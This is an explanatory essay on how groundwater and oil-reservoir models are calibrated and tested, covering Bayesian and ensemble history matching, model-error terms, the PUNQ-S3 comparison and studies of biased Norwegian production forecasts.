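Konikow and John Bredehoeft used the Coachella Valley as one of three case histories in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*. They regard a model as a hypothesis about how an aquifer works. A failed forecast can refute it, but a match with the data cannot prove it, because other models could match the same data. Their 1993 editorial, *Ground-water models*, traces this view to the philosopher Karl Popper. It adds that the public takes "validated" to mean "correct", whatever caveats the modeller attaches.

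The USGS adopted their vocabulary. In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), it told staff to use the terms "history matching" or "model testing" instead, but conceded that changing the terms does not change how much confidence a model deserves.

Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues replied in 1992 that the conservation of mass was beyond dispute and Darcy's law was reliable in nearly all applications, as Andréassian (2023) recounts in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. A model's parameters and geometry were uncertain, they argued, but hydrologists could gain confidence in these by testing the model on data they had not used to calibrate it. The ecologist Rykiel later defined a model as valid for a purpose if it meets stated performance requirements.

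Rykiel's definition suits the Arizona case. An error of 47 feet, let alone 87, would matter a great deal to a farmer deciding how deep to drill. The model might still have been good enough to warn officials what would happen if pumping continued at the 1964 rate. Konikow's comparison cannot show whether it was, because pumping did not continue at that rate. Anderson did not state how much error would be acceptable for either use, so nobody could have said in advance what would count as failure.

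De Marsily's test would have helped Freyberg's students less. If a group had set aside a few observation wells and checked its model on them, it might have caught the harm done by cell-by-cell adjustment. But models with conductivities of 9.4 and 13.2 would probably both have passed, because they produce nearly the same water levels until someone lines the river. Swain's comparison with 1968–74 had the same limitation, because it ended more than a decade before the large deliveries of river water. In 1986, the hydrologist Vit Klemeš had proposed a harder test, in which modellers calibrate on one kind of period and test on another, for example a wet period and then a dry one. This is closer to forecasting, but it requires past records that cover contrasting conditions.

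Konikow and Bredehoeft's argument applies both to the model that forecast Freyberg's wells to within 0.3 metres and to the one that missed by 8 metres, so it doesn't help a modeller choose between them. A flow measurement and a realistic limit on the conductivities did help, though neither proved anything.

The hydrologist Keith Beven recommends keeping every model whose errors stay within stated limits, and revising that collection as new data arrive. Limits that are too tight can exclude the models that forecast best. Among the models with a single conductivity, the four closest fits missed the measured levels by 0.48 or 0.49 metres and all forecast badly, while the versions that forecast best missed by 0.53 or 0.54. Hunt and colleagues had assumed a typical measurement error of 1 metre, which makes that difference in fit negligible. A modeller who kept only the closest fits would have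 discarded the better models and kept several that all had far too much recharge.

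## Ensemble and Bayesian calibration, and what model error does to them

An engineer with several models that fit an oil field's past data well can run them all forward and use the spread of their forecasts to estimate the uncertainty. If 80 of 100 models forecast that the field will produce more than 4 million cubic metres of oil, the engineer might report an 80% chance. That figure is meaningful only if the ensemble contains different kinds of model in the right proportions. A search that stays in the first region of good fits it finds, as searches of the fault model often did, can fill an ensemble with near-copies of one wrong model. Those models' forecasts will agree closely even if the data barely constrain the field.

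Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines the right proportions. Engineers cannot apply it exactly to a real field, so they approximate it, which introduces errors. A more serious problem is that if every model in the ensemble is wrong, even an exact calculation can give a narrow range around a false answer.

### Bayes' rule with two unknowns

Let m stand for a model's parameters and d for the measurements. Bayes' rule is then

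p(m | d) ∝ p(d | m) × p(m)

The last factor, p(m), is the prior, the probability of each set of parameter values before the analyst considers the production data. In an oil field, it comes from rock samples, instruments lowered down wells, seismic surveys and general geological knowledge, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Production Forecasts* (2001). The likelihood, p(d | m), is the probability of obtaining the actual measurements if those parameter values were true. Multiplying the two and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, p(m | d), the probability of each set of parameter values given those measurements.

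If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−misfit/2), where the misfit is the sum of squared gaps in units of the measurement error. Two models with misfits of 5 and 7 have likelihoods that differ by a factor of about 2.7. For the exponential and the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000, the expected misfits after five periods differed by only 0.12, which gives a factor of about 1.06, so an analyst should keep both.

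A small example shows what happens to the parameters. Two streams with unknown flows, a and b, join above a gauge. The analyst's priors for the two flows are independent, each with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The gauge measures only the combined flow and reads 10, with a typical error of 0.5.

Before the measurement, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the sum is 4 + 4 = 8, so its standard deviation is 2.83. To combine a normal prior with a normal measurement, the analyst adds the reciprocals of their variances, which gives the reciprocal of the new variance. Here 1/8 + 1/0.25 = 4.125, so the new variance is 1/4.125 = 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The difference between the flows also starts with a standard deviation of 2.83, which doesn't change because the gauge gives no information about the difference. Since a = (sum + difference)/2, its variance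 is (0.24 + 8)/4 = 2.06.

| Quantity | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2.83 | 0.49 |
| a − b | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| a alone | 2.00 | 1.44 |

A perfect gauge would hardly improve on this, because the standard deviation of a would still be 1.41. The analyst has learned mainly how a and b are related. If a is higher than expected, b is almost certainly lower, and the correlation between them is now −0.94. Reporting only separate ranges for a and b would lose this information, and anyone who then combined them as if they were independent would get a standard deviation of about 2 for the total, which is four times too large. Each member of an ensemble must therefore be a complete set of parameter values, with a and b kept together.

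The measurement is very useful for predicting next year's flow at the gauge. But if a farmer plans to divert stream b, the flow will depend on a alone, and the measurement has removed little of the uncertainty about a. Some parameters, such as damage to the rock around wells that nobody has drilled yet, have no effect on the past. Unless the prior links them to other parameters, their posterior is the same as their prior, and an engineer who fixes them at one value will get a forecast range that is too narrow.

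### Drawing models at random and keeping some

The streams problem has an exact solution because the flows add up and all the distributions are normal. A reservoir simulator has no such solution. The most direct general method is rejection sampling. The analyst draws parameter values at random from the prior, runs the model, computes the misfit, and keeps the draw with probability exp(−misfit/2). After enough repetitions, the kept draws are a random sample from the posterior, because each combination of values appears in proportion to its prior probability times its likelihood.

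In the streams example, the analyst always keeps a draw of 7 and 3, because the sum matches the reading of 10 exactly. A draw of 6 and 5 misses the reading by 1, or two typical errors, so its misfit is 4 and the chance of keeping it is about 14%. For a draw of 6 and 7, the misfit is 36 and the chance is about one in 66 million. On average the analyst keeps 17% of all draws, which is quite efficient.

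Accepted draws become rarer as the number of unknowns and the amount of data grow. With ten such pairs of streams, each with its own gauge, only about one draw in 39 million would pass all ten tests. Abdollahzadeh (2014) reports in *Adaptive Algorithms for History Matching and Uncertainty Quantification* that a small test reservoir took 15 seconds to simulate on a single processor. At that speed, the analyst would wait nearly 19 years for one accepted draw.

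Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) wastes fewer runs. It moves through the parameter values in small random steps, accepting or rejecting each one so that, in the long run, it visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. But each step starts from the one before, so the work is hard to split among many computers. *Quantifying Uncertainty for the PUNQ-S3 Problem in a Bayesian Setting* describes both methods as theoretically sound but too inefficient for practical use in reservoir modelling. Both methods suit models that run in a fraction of a second. Forecasters have filtered the simulated futures of an AI timelines model in a similar way.

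### Moving an ensemble towards the data

Instead of discarding poor draws, an engineer can adjust them. A common way to do this is the ensemble smoother with multiple data assimilation, or ES-MDA, which Emerick, the Petrobras engineer, and Reynolds published in 2013. Rammay, Elsheikh and Chen (2019), in *Quantification of prediction uncertainty using imperfect subsurface models with model error estimation*, set out the steps:

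1. Choose the number of rounds and an inflation factor, α, which is usually the same number.
2. Draw an ensemble of parameter sets from the prior and run the simulator on each.
3. Give each member its own copy of the measurements, with random errors added that are √α times as large as the real ones.
4. Work out, from the ensemble, how the parameters and the simulated measurements vary together.
5. Shift each member's parameters by the update equation below, and run the simulator again.
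6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until all the rounds are complete.

The update equation is

new m = old m + C_MD × (C_DD + α C_D)⁻¹ × (d_uc − d)

Here d is the member's simulated data and d_uc is its noisy copy of the real data, so the last bracket is the difference the update is meant to reduce. C_MD is the covariance between the parameters and the simulated data, which measures how strongly they vary together. C_DD is the covariance of the simulated data with themselves, and C_D is the covariance of the measurement errors. With a single measurement, the power of −1 means division.

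If the analyst of the two streams chooses four rounds, α is 4. In the first round, C_MD is 4 for each stream, C_DD is 8 and α C_D is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so each flow moves by 4/9 of the gap. For a member with flows of 6 and 7 and a noisy copy of the reading equal to 10, the gap is 10 − 13 = −3, and both flows fall by 1.33, to 4.67 and 5.67. Their sum drops from 13 to 10.33. The difference between them is still 1, as it should be, because the gauge did not measure it.

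Over the four rounds, the ensemble's standard deviation for the sum falls from 2.83 to 0.94, 0.69, 0.57 and finally 0.49, which is the exact answer. Reusing the measurement in each round does not overcount it, because α makes its error variance four times the original value every time. Several small steps help because the equation treats the relationship between parameters and data as a straight line. In a real simulator the relationship is curved, and the engineer can re-estimate the slope after each step.

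ES-MDA needs little enough computation to be practical for real fields. An ensemble of 100 members and four rounds needs a few hundred simulations, and the engineer can run all the members at once. However, the method reproduces Bayes' rule exactly only if the relationship is a straight line and the ensemble is extremely large. It is likely to work poorly on a surface with several separate bowls, like that of the fault model, because one average slope cannot describe them all.

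Small ensembles introduce another error. Among 100 randomly drawn pairs of streams, the difference between the flows will by chance be slightly correlated with their sum, so the update will slightly narrow the spread of the differences even though the gauge gives no information about them. With thousands of parameters and many measurements, the effects of these chance correlations accumulate until the members are nearly identical, which engineers call ensemble collapse. *Distinguishing Signal from Noise in History Matching* describes underestimated uncertainty as one of the main problems with ensemble methods. One of its checks is to add dummy parameters that have no effect on the simulator. A correct update should not change their spread, so any narrowing must come from noise. An engineer can run this check on a real field without knowing the true parameter values.

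### Ruling values out

Some analysts set themselves a more modest aim. They do not try to assign a probability to every set of parameter values, and only discard those that could not reasonably have produced the data. Statisticians often use the name "history matching" for this method alone, although engineers use it for calibration in general. For each set of parameter values, the analyst computes an implausibility:

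I(m) = |measurement − f(m)| / √(V_measurement + V_model + V_emulator)

The numerator is the gap between the measurement and the model's output, f(m). The square root contains the variances of three possible sources of that gap: measurement error, model error, and the inaccuracy of any emulator, a fast approximation that the analyst uses in place of the full simulator. The usual cut-off is 3, because at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. The analyst discards parameter sets above the cut-off, builds a better emulator for the remaining region, and screens again. When there are many measurements, a parameter set usually has to pass on the one it fits worst or second-worst.

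For the streams, with no model error and no emulator, the square root is 0.5. The analyst keeps every pair of flows with a sum between 8.5 and 11.5, a range that contained 40% of the prior probability. Flows of 1 and 9 are kept, as are flows of 5 and 5, and the method does not rank them. It produces a region of acceptable values, from which an analyst can calculate bounds on a forecast but not probabilities.

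Implausibility can also rule out every candidate. Suppose the gauge read 25 and the analyst were certain that neither stream could exceed 10. The largest possible sum, 20, is ten typical errors below the reading, so every candidate is ruled out and the analyst knows that the model, the limits or the gauge must be wrong. Bayes' rule would still produce a posterior, with nearly all its probability close to flows of 10 and 10, because it only compares the candidates with one another. A Bayesian analyst can notice the problem by checking how badly the best models fit the data, but this is a separate step.

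The formula also requires the analyst to quantify model error before discarding anything. Setting V_model to zero assumes the model is perfect, an assumption analysts often make implicitly in ordinary Bayesian calibration.

### Ten organisations and one synthetic field

In the late 1990s, the European Union helped pay for PUNQ (production forecasting with uncertainty quantification), a project that compared these methods. Ten European universities, research institutes and oil companies took part. The project set out to investigate the "not so evident relation" between a good history match and a good forecast, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Its best-known test case is PUNQ-S3.

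One participant invented the reservoir, basing it on a real field that the oil company Elf operated. The model has five layers and 2,660 blocks, of which 1,761 are active. A fault bounds the field on two sides, a strong aquifer supports the pressure from the other two, and six wells produce oil from around a small gas cap. The wells were tested for a year, stood idle for three, and then produced at a target rate of 150 cubic metres a day each. The other participants received eight years of well pressures, water content and gas–oil ratios, with realistic noise, plus rock measurements from the wells and a short geological description. They had to forecast total oil production after 16.5 years and state how uncertain they were.

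Abdollahzadeh gives the true answer as 3.87 million cubic metres. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Production Forecasts*, the participants "came up with a wide range of answers". Abdollahzadeh plots the original ranges and some later ones on an axis from 3.2 to 4.2 million. The set-up left little room for wider disagreement. Six wells that always met their target would produce roughly 4 million cubic metres, and about a third of the production period was already in the history. The remaining uncertainty was mostly about how soon the wells would fall short of the target. Since all the participants had the same data, the differences came from their choices of prior, parameters and method.

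Published studies disagreed about whether the ranges contained the true answer. The first comparison suggested that one method, randomized maximum likelihood (RML), was biased. For each member of the ensemble, RML draws a model from the prior, adds random errors to the data, and finds the parameter values that best reconcile the two. *Quantifying Uncertainty for the PUNQ-S3 Problem in a Bayesian Setting* reran RML and concluded that the earlier implementation was faulty. When implemented correctly, RML produced a range of forecasts that contained the truth, and the ensemble Kalman filter, a relative of ES-MDA, produced a range of similar width. The paper acknowledges that the proofs behind RML apply only when the data depend linearly on the parameters, which production data do not.

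Hutahaean (2017), in *Multi-Objective Methods for History Matching, Uncertainty Prediction and Optimisation in Reservoir Modelling*, later tested how much the choice of parameters matters. One version of the model had 12 regions of uniform rock and 24 parameters, and the other had 34 regions and 38 parameters. Hutahaean also compared searches that minimised a single total misfit with searches that computed separate misfits for two groups of three wells and looked for models with different compromises between the two misfits. Hutahaean ran each combination ten times with different random numbers, calculated P10 and P90, the values that the outcome should fall below with probabilities of 10% and 90%, and checked whether the true production lay between them.

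| Parameters | Search | Ranges that held the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | One total misfit | 10 of 10 |
| 38 | One total misfit | 2 of 10 |
| 24 | Two separate misfits | 10 of 10 |
| 38 | Two separate misfits | 10 of 10 |

The search that minimised a single total misfit found models that fitted better, on average, than those from the search for compromises. It did so by concentrating on one region of good fits, and with 38 parameters the resulting ranges usually missed the truth. The more detailed version also fitted the data less well than the simpler one, despite its extra parameters.

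The range between P10 and P90 should contain the outcome 80% of the time across many different fields, but all forty runs concerned the same field and the same true answer. Ten successes out of ten do not show that the ranges had the right width, because ranges that were far too wide would also have contained the answer every time. The drop from ten successes to two is more informative. The data and the true answer were the same in both cases, so the stated uncertainty depended heavily on how the analyst had divided up the rock and searched for matches.

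Abdollahzadeh found something similar using 45 porosity parameters and three search algorithms, each with 3,000 simulations. A separate procedure then weighted the resulting models by their posterior probability. For one fixed set of models, the weighting gave a P10 of about 3.79 million cubic metres, a P50 (the value the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of) of 3.94 million and a P90 of 4.06 million. (Abdollahzadeh labels P10 and P90 the other way round, as part of the oil industry does.) Repeating the weighting with new random numbers changed these values by no more than 0.002 million. A range can therefore look very stable when an analyst repeats only the last step, even though a different search or a different set of regions would have changed it much more.

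### Narrow ranges around wrong answers

Participants in PUNQ-S3 had the advantage of knowing the size of the measurement errors and using simulators with essentially the right physics. Their main model error came from treating whole regions of rock as uniform. Engineers working on real fields have to simplify much more.

The usual Bayesian methods, including RML and the ensemble Kalman filter, assume that the simulator can reproduce field data to within the measurement error. Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) paper 175121 rejects this assumption for real fields. JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016) summarises the paper, with the question of whether such calibration is "another way to underestimate forecast uncertainty" in its subtitle. The SPE paper uses realistic but inaccurate models to show that conditioning them on large amounts of data risks understating the uncertainty.

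JPT reproduces a plot of 512 posterior forecasts of cumulative oil, gas and water, alongside the true outcome. The posterior had an "adjusted data constraint", which presumably means that the researchers had changed how closely the models had to follow the data, so the plot does not show ordinary Bayesian calibration failing.

The two-stream example shows how the failure happens. Suppose an unmapped spring adds 0.5 just above the gauge. The streams carry 9.5, but the analyst, whose model has no spring, attributes the whole flow of 10 to them. The analyst takes more and more readings, each with an independent error of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the readings average exactly 10.

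| Number of readings | 95% range for a + b | Distance of the truth from the centre, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.03–10.97 | 1 |
| 4 | 9.51–10.49 | 2 |
| 16 | 9.76–10.24 | 4 |
| 100 | 9.90–10.10 | 10 |

With one reading, the range is wide enough to include the true value of 9.5. With four readings, the range just misses it, and with a hundred, the analyst is almost certain of something false. No step in the calculation is mistaken. Averaging partly cancels independent measurement errors, so the range shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. But the spring adds the same 0.5 to every reading, so averaging doesn't reduce that error, and the likelihood contains no term for it.

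Production data are especially prone to this because wells supply so many readings. If a simulator overestimates the water rate for three years, roughly the same error recurs across a thousand daily measurements, and an analyst who enters them as independent treats them as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Enlarging the ensemble from 512 members to 5,000 would not help, because it would only describe the same false posterior more smoothly.

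Errors in the recorded data can cause the same trouble when engineers use the data as model inputs, as they often do with each well's production rate. *Formulating the history matching problem with consistent error statistics* calls the usual Bayesian formulation flawed because it treats the prediction model as perfect, even though the recorded rates only approximate what the reservoir produced. If a meter reads 3% too low, the simulation uses the wrong rate throughout, and calibration will then adjust the model's rock properties to compensate.

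How much harm this does depends on the forecast. If the spring keeps flowing, the analyst's forecast for the gauge will be very accurate, because the model has the right total, although for the wrong reason. But a forecast of the flow above the spring will be 0.5 too high, with an error bar of only 0.1.

The simplest protection is to give the data less weight. If the analyst multiplies the error variance of each of the 100 readings by 100, together they count as much as one original reading, and the range returns to 9.03–10.97. This works here because the error from the spring is about as large as the original measurement error. In general, the analyst has to guess the factor, and weakening all the data equally also loses information about quantities that the model represents well.

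### Adding a term for the model's own error

A more selective remedy is to include the model error in the equation:

measurement = model output + model error + measurement error

Statisticians call the middle term on the right the discrepancy. The analyst gives it a prior, like any other unknown, and calibrates it together with the parameters. It appears in the implausibility as V_model.

Rammay and colleagues built such a term for reservoir models by comparing an accurate simulator with a fast but crude one. They drew permeability maps from the prior, ran both simulators on each map, and took the difference between the outputs as a sample of the crude simulator's error. From many such samples they calculated the average error and a handful of curves that, added together in varying amounts, reproduced most of the variation around that average. During calibration they ran only the crude simulator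 and estimated the amounts of these curves along with the permeabilities. They added the leftover variation to the measurement error so that the calibration would not fit the error curves too closely.

They tried this on two problems, one in which the crude model's only fault was its coarse grid and another in which its geology was also wrong. According to Rammay (2020), *Calibration and prediction improvement of imperfect subsurface flow models*, the simplification reduced the grid from 75 × 75 blocks to 5 × 5. When the researchers ignored model error, calibration pushed the permeabilities to extreme values and biased the posterior. When they included the error term, the bias nearly disappeared, the forecasts became more accurate, and repeated runs with different starting ensembles agreed more closely.

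In this experiment the accurate simulator had also generated the "measurements", so the differences between the two simulators contained just the kind of error that the calibration had to correct. At a real field, the better simulator is also only a model, and anything it leaves out is missing from both. If neither includes the spring, subtracting one from the other will not reveal it. Christie, Pickup and colleagues (2008), in *Use of solution error models in history matching*, corrected an even simpler model, which treats a whole reservoir as a single tank, to match the accuracy of a full reservoir simulator. This saves a great deal of computing but leaves the full simulator's own errors in place.

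Without a better simulator, the analyst has to estimate the discrepancy from the field data, where it is mixed up with the parameters. The gauge now measures a + b + s, where s is the contribution of anything the model leaves out. It cannot separate s from the streams, just as it could not separate a from b. Suppose the analyst has 100 readings that average 10 and gives s a prior with mean zero.

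| Prior standard deviation of s | 95% range for a + b | Holds the true 9.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.90–10.10 | No |
| 0.1 | 9.78–10.22 | No |
| 0.5 | 9.03–10.97 | Yes |
| 1 | 8.15–11.85 | Yes |
| 3 | 5.97–14.03 | Yes |

In every row the model fits the gauge equally well and gives the same total of 10, to within about 0.1. The readings therefore barely help the analyst choose a row, and a thousand more would not change that. The width of the range comes almost entirely from what the analyst assumed about s. If that assumption is too small, the analyst is overconfident again, while one that is too large makes the measurement nearly useless for estimating the streams.

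Rammay, Elsheikh and Chen (2019), in *Identifiability of model discrepancy parameters in history matching*, describe the prior for the error curves as "quite subjective" and generally hard to define. They compared six ways of calibrating an imperfect reservoir model, including one that needed no prior for the error. It calibrated the model, used the remaining gaps between model and data to estimate the model's error, enlarged the assumed errors accordingly, and calibrated again. On its own, this approach was not among the three best, probably because the first calibration had already adjusted the parameters to compensate for part of the model's error, so the remaining gaps understated it. In the example of the streams, those gaps would show no trace of the spring. The three best approaches all used information from pairs of accurate and inaccurate models, and one of them also used the remaining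 gaps.

An analyst has a better chance of separating the two when the discrepancy leaves a pattern in the data that no change in the parameters could reproduce. If the spring ran only in winter while both streams flowed steadily, the readings would rise each winter, and the analyst could estimate the spring's flow from the size of the rise. But a reservoir model's errors often build up gradually as water advances through the rock, and a change in permeability can have much the same effect. A different kind of measurement can separate the two, as a single flow reading did for Freyberg's aquifer. For the streams, a second gauge above the spring would be enough.

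Even an accurately estimated discrepancy may not hold in the future. A correction fitted to six existing wells describes the simulator's errors at those wells under past production rates. If the company drills a seventh well or starts to inject water, the simulator's errors may change, and the analyst again has to assume how large they could be.

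## Oil production forecasts compared with actual production

Researchers need forecasts for many fields, not just one like PUNQ-S3, to test whether engineers' ranges contain the outcome as often as they should. Those forecasts must also have been recorded before anyone knew the outcome. The Norwegian government has collected such forecasts since the mid-1990s. On average they were too high, and their ranges were much too narrow. But the companies made them before the fields had produced any oil, so the errors cannot have come from fitting models to past production.

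### Thirty-two Norwegian fields

A company that wants to develop an oil field off Norway must give the authorities a production forecast for each year of the field's life. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate collects these forecasts and asks for an expected value, a low estimate (preferably P10) and a high one (P90). Actual production is public, but the forecasts are confidential. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Production Forecasting*, after agreeing not to name any fields or companies. They used the forecasts from the final investment decision, when a company commits to a project.

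Many of the projects started late, by an average of 202 days on an expected development time of two years and eight months. A late field falls short of its forecast even if the reservoir performs as predicted. To remove this effect, the researchers aligned the first year of production in each forecast with the field's actual first year. If a company had expected oil from 2005 and got it from 2007, they compared the forecast for 2005 with production in 2007. They then totaled the first four years, because later production contributes less to a project's value and often depends on extra wells that were not in the original plan.

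After this adjustment the data set had 55 fields, but only 32 had usable ranges. For some of the others, the company had left out P10 and P90 or set them equal to the expected value.

Actual production fell between P10 and P90 at 10 of the 32 fields (31%), instead of the expected 80% or so. It fell below P10 at 59% of all 32 fields, instead of 10%, and below the median forecast at 27 fields. If each field independently had a 50% chance of falling below its median, the probability of 27 or more doing so would be about 1 in 18,000. About 30% of the fields produced less than half of what their companies had expected.

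The 31% may exaggerate how narrow the ranges were. To get a range for the four-year total, Bratvold and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each year's forecast, then added the means and the variances. Adding variances is correct only if each year's production is independent of the others, but a field that produces less than forecast in its first year will usually do so in its second. If the four years had equal variances and were perfectly correlated, the correct range would be about twice as wide. The government's early guidelines also did not specify which probabilities the low and high estimates should represent, so some companies may not have meant them as P10 and P90.

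### A larger sample

Two later studies by Nesvold and Bratvold, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (2022) and *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (2022), extended the comparison to 71 fields that started producing between 1995 and 2020. For most of these fields, Nesvold and Bratvold had the company's own range for cumulative production up to each year, so they did not need to construct one by adding variances.

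| | Well-calibrated forecaster | 32 fields, four years | 71 fields, two years | 66 fields, four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes below P10 | 10% | 59% | Almost 60% | About 40% |
| Outcomes between P10 and P90 | 80% | 31% | About 25% | About 50% |

The four-year figures are more reliable than the two-year ones because delays within the starting year affect them much less. The forecasts give the year in which production should start but not the month, so a field due in January that starts in November loses ten months of production even after the researchers have aligned the years. The last column is therefore probably the best estimate. It makes the companies' forecasts look better than the original study did, but their ranges still missed about half of the outcomes.

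Nesvold and Bratvold also separated optimism from overconfidence, which the raw percentages combine. Optimism means that the expected value is too high. Overconfidence, which they call overprecision, means that the range is too narrow even after correcting for optimism. When they lowered every forecast by the average shortfall, around 20% in the first five years, fewer outcomes fell below P10, but the number above P90 rose by about as much. The share inside the range hardly changed, so the forecasts were still badly overconfident after the correction.

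Roughly three-quarters of the lost value arose after production had begun, and late starts accounted for the rest. Nesvold and Bratvold compared the first four years of production with the forecasts, discounting future oil at 8.5% a year, as an investor would discount future income. Production was worth 24% less than expected with the forecast and actual start years aligned, and 31% less with the delays included.

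Average production caught up with the forecasts after about ten years. But by then companies had put a lot of extra money into the fields that were doing well, so these were no longer the projects the forecasts had described.

The shortfall is not limited to Norway. According to *Reservoir Forecast Quality*, published reviews suggest that the industry as a whole produces only about 75% of what it forecasts when it approves projects.

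### Sixteen features that did not predict the bias

Engineers often blame a missed forecast on a feature of the field, such as complicated rock or too few test wells. If they were generally right, such features should predict which forecasts will fail. Nesvold and Bratvold collected 16 features of each field, including its size, the water depth, the quality and complexity of the reservoir, the number of appraisal wells, the year of the investment decision and the oil price in the two years before that decision.

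When the variables were tested one at a time, only the two measures of reservoir quality had a clear statistical relationship with production relative to forecast. Even that relationship is doubtful, because only two fields were rated outside the middle of the scale for a reservoir's best rock. The government also updates its descriptions as a field produces, so it may have given a field a worse description after production disappointed.

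They then used all 16 features to train several machine learning methods to predict which fields would fall below P10, which forecasts would be poor in general, and how far production would differ from the expected value. They trained each method on nine-tenths of the fields and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every field. In every case, predicting the average of the other fields worked better.

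With about 70 fields, these tests could easily miss a modest effect, so the study's title is a little too strong. The study does show that a company could not have used these features to identify its bad forecasts in advance. But the company could have predicted that its forecasts would be too high on average.

### A forecast from abandoned fields

A reference class forecast uses that kind of knowledge. It comes from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases, without a detailed model of the new one. Nesvold and Bratvold built theirs from 19 Norwegian fields that had already closed, so that the whole history of production was known:

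1. Rescale each old field's production curve so that its lifetime and its total production both equal 1, leaving only the shape.
2. Average the 19 shapes, giving more weight to fields close in size to the new one.
3. Stretch the average shape to the lifetime that past fields of that size would suggest.
4. Scale it so that the total equals the company's own estimate of how much oil the new field will eventually produce.
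5. Multiply the resulting cumulative curve by 0.4 to get P10 and by 1.6 to get P90.

If the curve gives 10 million barrels for the first four years, the range is 4 to 16 million. The method's only geological input is the company's estimate of the total, and it uses no simulator.

The reference forecast did better than the companies' forecasts on both faults. Actual production averaged almost exactly its expected value, and about the right share of outcomes fell between its P10 and P90. It also did better on a score that penalises width, since very wide ranges can hold the right share of outcomes without being useful. Statistical corrections to the companies' forecasts did only slightly better than the reference forecast. In a master's thesis from the same university, *Debiasing Production Forecasts Through Reference Class Forecasting* (2020), a related adjustment raised the share of outcomes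 inside the companies' 80% ranges from 33% to 77%.

Nesvold and Bratvold call their forecast "zero-skill", which slightly understates the engineers' contribution, since step 4 uses their estimate of the field's total. The old fields replaced the companies' view of how quickly the oil would come out and how uncertain that was. The test of the expected value is convincing because the shapes came from fields outside the sample, most of which had started before 1995. The test of the range is weaker because the multipliers are rough estimates from past data, and if those data included the fields in the sample, the ranges were bound to fit fairly well.

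The method also did worse on recent projects. Among fields that started producing between 2014 and 2020, more than the expected 10% fell below the reference forecast's P10. A reference class helps only if new cases resemble the old ones, and these fields had done worse than earlier ones.

### Honest error, misstatement and selection

Bratvold and colleagues sort the causes of bias into "delusions" and "deceptions". Delusions are honest mistakes that planners make when they concentrate on the details of their own project and overlook how often similar projects have run into trouble. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. In a deception, planners deliberately overstate the production forecast to get their project approved. They run little risk because they have often moved to another job before the field produces any oil.

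The evidence for deception is thin. Bratvold and colleagues found that forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when a project would need more oil to look profitable. The relationship was weak for prices and forecasts from the same year, and strong only with a lag of three years. They had also smoothed the forecast errors over time, and two smooth curves can easily appear related by chance. In the larger sample, the oil price before the investment decision did not predict the bias. For 12 fields, Nesvold and Bratvold also compared the government's figures with the companies' internal plans and found them almost identical. So if anyone inflated the numbers, they probably did so before the company made its own decision, and not just for the authorities.

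Bratvold and colleagues reject companies' usual explanation, bad luck, because luck should produce errors that average out near zero, and companies that learned from unlucky surprises should improve. Instead, production fell short of forecasts on average, and companies did not improve overall. The typical shortfall shrank from about half of the forecast for projects approved in 1996 to nothing in 2008, but returned to about half by 2017, while the yearly number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%. The figures for the newest projects are uncertain because they cover only the first one to three years of production, when shortfalls tend to be largest. But Nesvold and Bratvold used four years of production for every field and also found that the bias had, if anything, grown.

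The argument about averages is incomplete, though, because the data include only projects that companies approved. Suppose a company considers 100 fields that would each produce 10 million barrels. Its forecasts scatter evenly above and below 10 million, and it approves only the fields with forecasts above 11 million. Every approved field will produce less than forecast, even though the full set of forecasts was honest and unbiased. This kind of selection must contribute something to the Norwegian shortfall, but we can't tell from the data how much. The companies would still be partly at fault, since they could have learned from earlier projects to expect it.

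Selection can also occur inside a single model. Engineers often let a computer search for the most productive places to drill, and the search will favour places where the model overestimates production. *Production Forecasting* (2019), a conference abstract on why recovery forecasts are too high, attributes perhaps 10–25% of the overestimation to this practice. It attributes another 15–25% to sparse data, 20–40% to how engineers build models, for example with blocks that are too coarse, and 30–40% to human bias. These are rough judgments based on many projects, but they suggest that better incentives alone would not eliminate the overestimation.

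### No production history to match

When the Norwegian companies made their forecasts, they had rock samples, seismic surveys and perhaps some short well tests, but not yet years of oil, water and pressure readings for their models to reproduce. The forecasts therefore don't measure how often a well-matched model fails. The results can also be explained without non-uniqueness, the fact that many different reservoirs fit the same data. If nothing else is wrong, an engineer who reports the forecasts of all those reservoirs will give a wide range that reflects the real uncertainty.

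An engineer's forecast is overconfident when it leaves out some of the possible reservoirs or gives them too little weight. It is too optimistic when the ones left out are mostly those that would produce less oil. Both errors can occur whether or not the field has a production history. A company could therefore use past fields to correct its usual bias and still not know which to believe of two models that both fit the data from its newest field.

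### Forecasts from history-matched models

Comparisons for history-matched models are much rarer. *Comparison of Predictions from Reservoir Models to Actual Production Data* (Ezekwe, 2002) gives two, both for deep reservoirs in the Gulf of Mexico that hold gas and condensate (a light oil that separates from the gas). At first the wells produced gas with almost no water while the pressure fell steeply. Later, water production rose rapidly. Ezekwe matched a model of each reservoir to its production data, used it to predict future production, and compared the predictions with what happened.

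| Reservoir | Error for gas | Error for condensate | Error for water |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-4/4A | 0.3% | 5.0% | 25.6% |
| M-6 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 12.4% |

These are good results, especially for a company that sells gas and condensate. They balance the example of the fault model, whose false matches became inaccurate as soon as the history ended. The gas figures are less impressive if Ezekwe made the simulated wells produce gas at close to the real rate, as is done during history matching. The gas total would then have come out right almost automatically, and the errors for water would be the real test of the models.

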